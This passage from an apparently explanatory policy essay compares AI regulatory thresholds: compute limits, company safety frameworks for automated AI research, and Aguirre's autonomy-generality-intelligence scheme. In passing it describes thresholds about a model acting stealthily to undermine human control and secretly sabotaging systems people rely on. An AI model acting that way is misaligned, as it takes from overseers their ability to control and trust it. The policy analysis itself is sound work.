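This is two millionths of 10²⁵ FLOP, so adding it to the total would make no noticeable difference. Yet in those tests, running Mythos Preview for longer made it more dangerous, and the compute this took was negligible compared with training.

A scaffold is an even harder case. Connecting a model to a command line can take hardly any computation and adds nothing to its training compute, but it may greatly increase the model's agency and action space. A threshold on training compute therefore provides almost no information about either.

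Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that running for longer usually helps a strong model more than a weak one. A weak agent may only repeat its mistakes, as AutoGPT did. Training compute would then still be a useful first sign of which models could become dangerous when run for longer. This argument justifies using the threshold to decide which models to test, provided that testers give each model good tools and plenty of running time.

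### What companies commit to watch for

AI companies also set their own thresholds in published safety frameworks, which list abilities serious enough to require stronger safeguards. Several of these thresholds concern automated AI research, because a model that could do it might speed up progress in every other ability and leave people little time to react.

| Framework | Threshold for automated research, in summary |
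|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "High" | The model helps as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| The same framework, "Critical" | The model is a research agent better than human scientists, or a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Using the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, or the model can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |
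| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | The model can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams; for AI, this means two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in one year |

Some of these thresholds measure what the model can do by itself, and others measure how much faster research goes when people use it. A model can cross the second kind without crossing the first. Suppose a model does 90% of every researcher's work almost instantly but can't do the remaining 10%. Research then goes about ten times as fast, although the model can't fully replace a single researcher. A company that checked only whether the model could replace researchers would miss this speedup.

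Measuring speed has the opposite weakness, because progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to the model. A company that doubles its supply of chips may improve its models faster with the same tools. The result also depends on the baseline. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Two honest evaluators with the same data could disagree about whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold.

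Automated research takes many steps towards a goal, so these thresholds require skill at agent tasks, but they don't measure whether a model tends to pursue goals that nobody gave it. Google DeepMind's framework comes closer with separate levels for "instrumental reasoning", which cover whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. But a model could have these abilities without any inclination to use them.

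Anthropic's 2026 policy has another threshold for opportunities to commit serious sabotage. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. The threshold is unusual because it combines agency with action space and with how people use the system. A model below the threshold could meet it if a company gave it more access. The threshold could miss a model with little access today that a customer is about to connect to a bank's internal systems.

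The companies choose these thresholds and can change them. The state laws give them some legal weight, since large developers must publish their frameworks, and California can penalise a developer that fails to follow its own. This gives companies a reason to set vague thresholds, which are harder to violate.

### Aguirre's overlap of three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed rules based directly on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) defines AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", meaning a system that is high in all three. "Intelligence" here means capability, or how well a system performs. "Autonomy" covers both acting without supervision and pursuing goals over many steps, so it includes agency.

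Aguirre uses "Tool AI" for systems that lack at least one of the three properties. This is broader than Karnofsky's "tool", which only calculates and displays results. A self-driving car is a tool in Aguirre's sense even though it acts, because it isn't general. Aguirre argues that systems with one or two of the properties can deliver most of what people want from AI, such as new medicines and scientific help, while remaining much easier to control. Combining all three would let a system replace people broadly or escape their control.

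The proposed rules become stricter with the number of properties.

| Strong in | Example | Requirements, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | A spam filter | None |
| One | AlphaFold | None for training; rules for deployment depend on the risk and the use |
| Two | A driverless taxi, or a leading chatbot that answers one question at a time | Registration before training; before deployment, independent audits and a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low |
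| All three | A leading model that works on its own for hours | Government approval of a safety plan before training; before deployment, a much stronger guarantee that people can control the system and switch it off |

Separately, Aguirre would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and systems that run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, until countries agreed to lift the limits. Developers of systems in the overlap would also face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they weren't careless. This liability would give companies a financial reason to leave out one of the properties, which would work against the market pressure towards agents that Branwen describes.

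One objection to counting properties is that danger doesn't rise neatly with their number. A biological design tool might be strong only in capability, which puts it in the second row of the table. A driverless taxi is one row lower and faces stricter rules, although misuse of the tool could kill far more people. Aguirre's rules allow strict conditions for a dangerous use of a tool with one strong property, so the regulator could correct this. But the strictness would then depend mostly on the regulator's judgement about the use and very little on the number of properties. Counting makes more sense for loss of control, which depends much more on the combination of properties.

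The scheme also treats the properties as features of a system, although customers can add autonomy after release. A chatbot that answers one question at a time is strong in the other two properties, and a short program that calls it in a loop may make it strong in autonomy as well. If the rules applied only to the finished system, a developer could sell the model under the lighter rules and let the customer add the loop. But nearly every leading chatbot would have to meet the strictest rules if they covered any model that could be made autonomous. This problem is hardest to solve for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can keep track of every loop built around them.

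Each property also needs its own cutoff between "strong" and "weak". The four-score study shows how hard this is for generality alone, and agency has no comparable test. A developer would have an incentive to argue that its agent was only moderately autonomous because a person briefly checks its work once a day.

Aguirre's limit on running speed addresses part of the objection about computation after training, but it is loose for a single agent. With the 100-billion-parameter model above, 10²⁰ FLOP per second would allow about 500 million tokens a second, enough for five complete hacking attempts every second. The limit would restrain very large groups of AI systems working together, but an ordinary agent could still run for weeks.

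The leading models of late 2026 already have all three properties. Aguirre's 2025 proposal mainly aimed to stop developers before they reached that point. Applied now, the same rules would have to restrict products that companies depend on, which is politically much harder. Supporters could still use the scheme to keep the combination from becoming stronger, but they would have to agree on a threshold well above "strong".

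### The thresholds compared

| Rule or proposal | What sets it off | Property it stands for | A system it wrongly catches or misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU test for general-purpose models | More than 10²³ FLOP, plus language, or images or video from text | Generality | Catches a speech transcriber until the definition overrides the test |
| Four-score proposal by Burden and colleagues | An average score above a chosen line | Generality, mixed with capability | Misses GPT-4o if the line is 4.0 |
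| EU presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Capability relative to the leading models | Catches models well behind the leaders |
| EU designation | The Commission's judgement, including autonomy, tools and users | Capability or impact, with some autonomy and action space | Can miss a model whose customers later give it more autonomy |
| Revoked 2023 US order, biological threshold | More than 10²³ FLOP, mainly on biological sequences | Capability in one domain | Missed small tools such as EVEscape; would have caught a plant-gene model |
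| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Generality and capability, plus the developer's size | Miss a strong distilled model below the line |
| June 2026 US order | A classified test of cyber ability | Capability in one domain | Misses a poor hacker that is an excellent guide to making pathogens |
| Company thresholds for automated research | Replacing researchers, or speeding research up | Capability at long tasks | Replacement tests miss a model that does 90% of everyone's work |
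| Anthropic's sabotage threshold | Heavy reliance, wide access and some ability to pursue goals secretly | Agency, action space and autonomy | Misses a model that is about to get wide access |
| Aguirre's proposal | The number of strong properties | All three, with agency and autonomy combined | Treats a dangerous biological tool more lightly than a driverless taxi, unless regulators step in |
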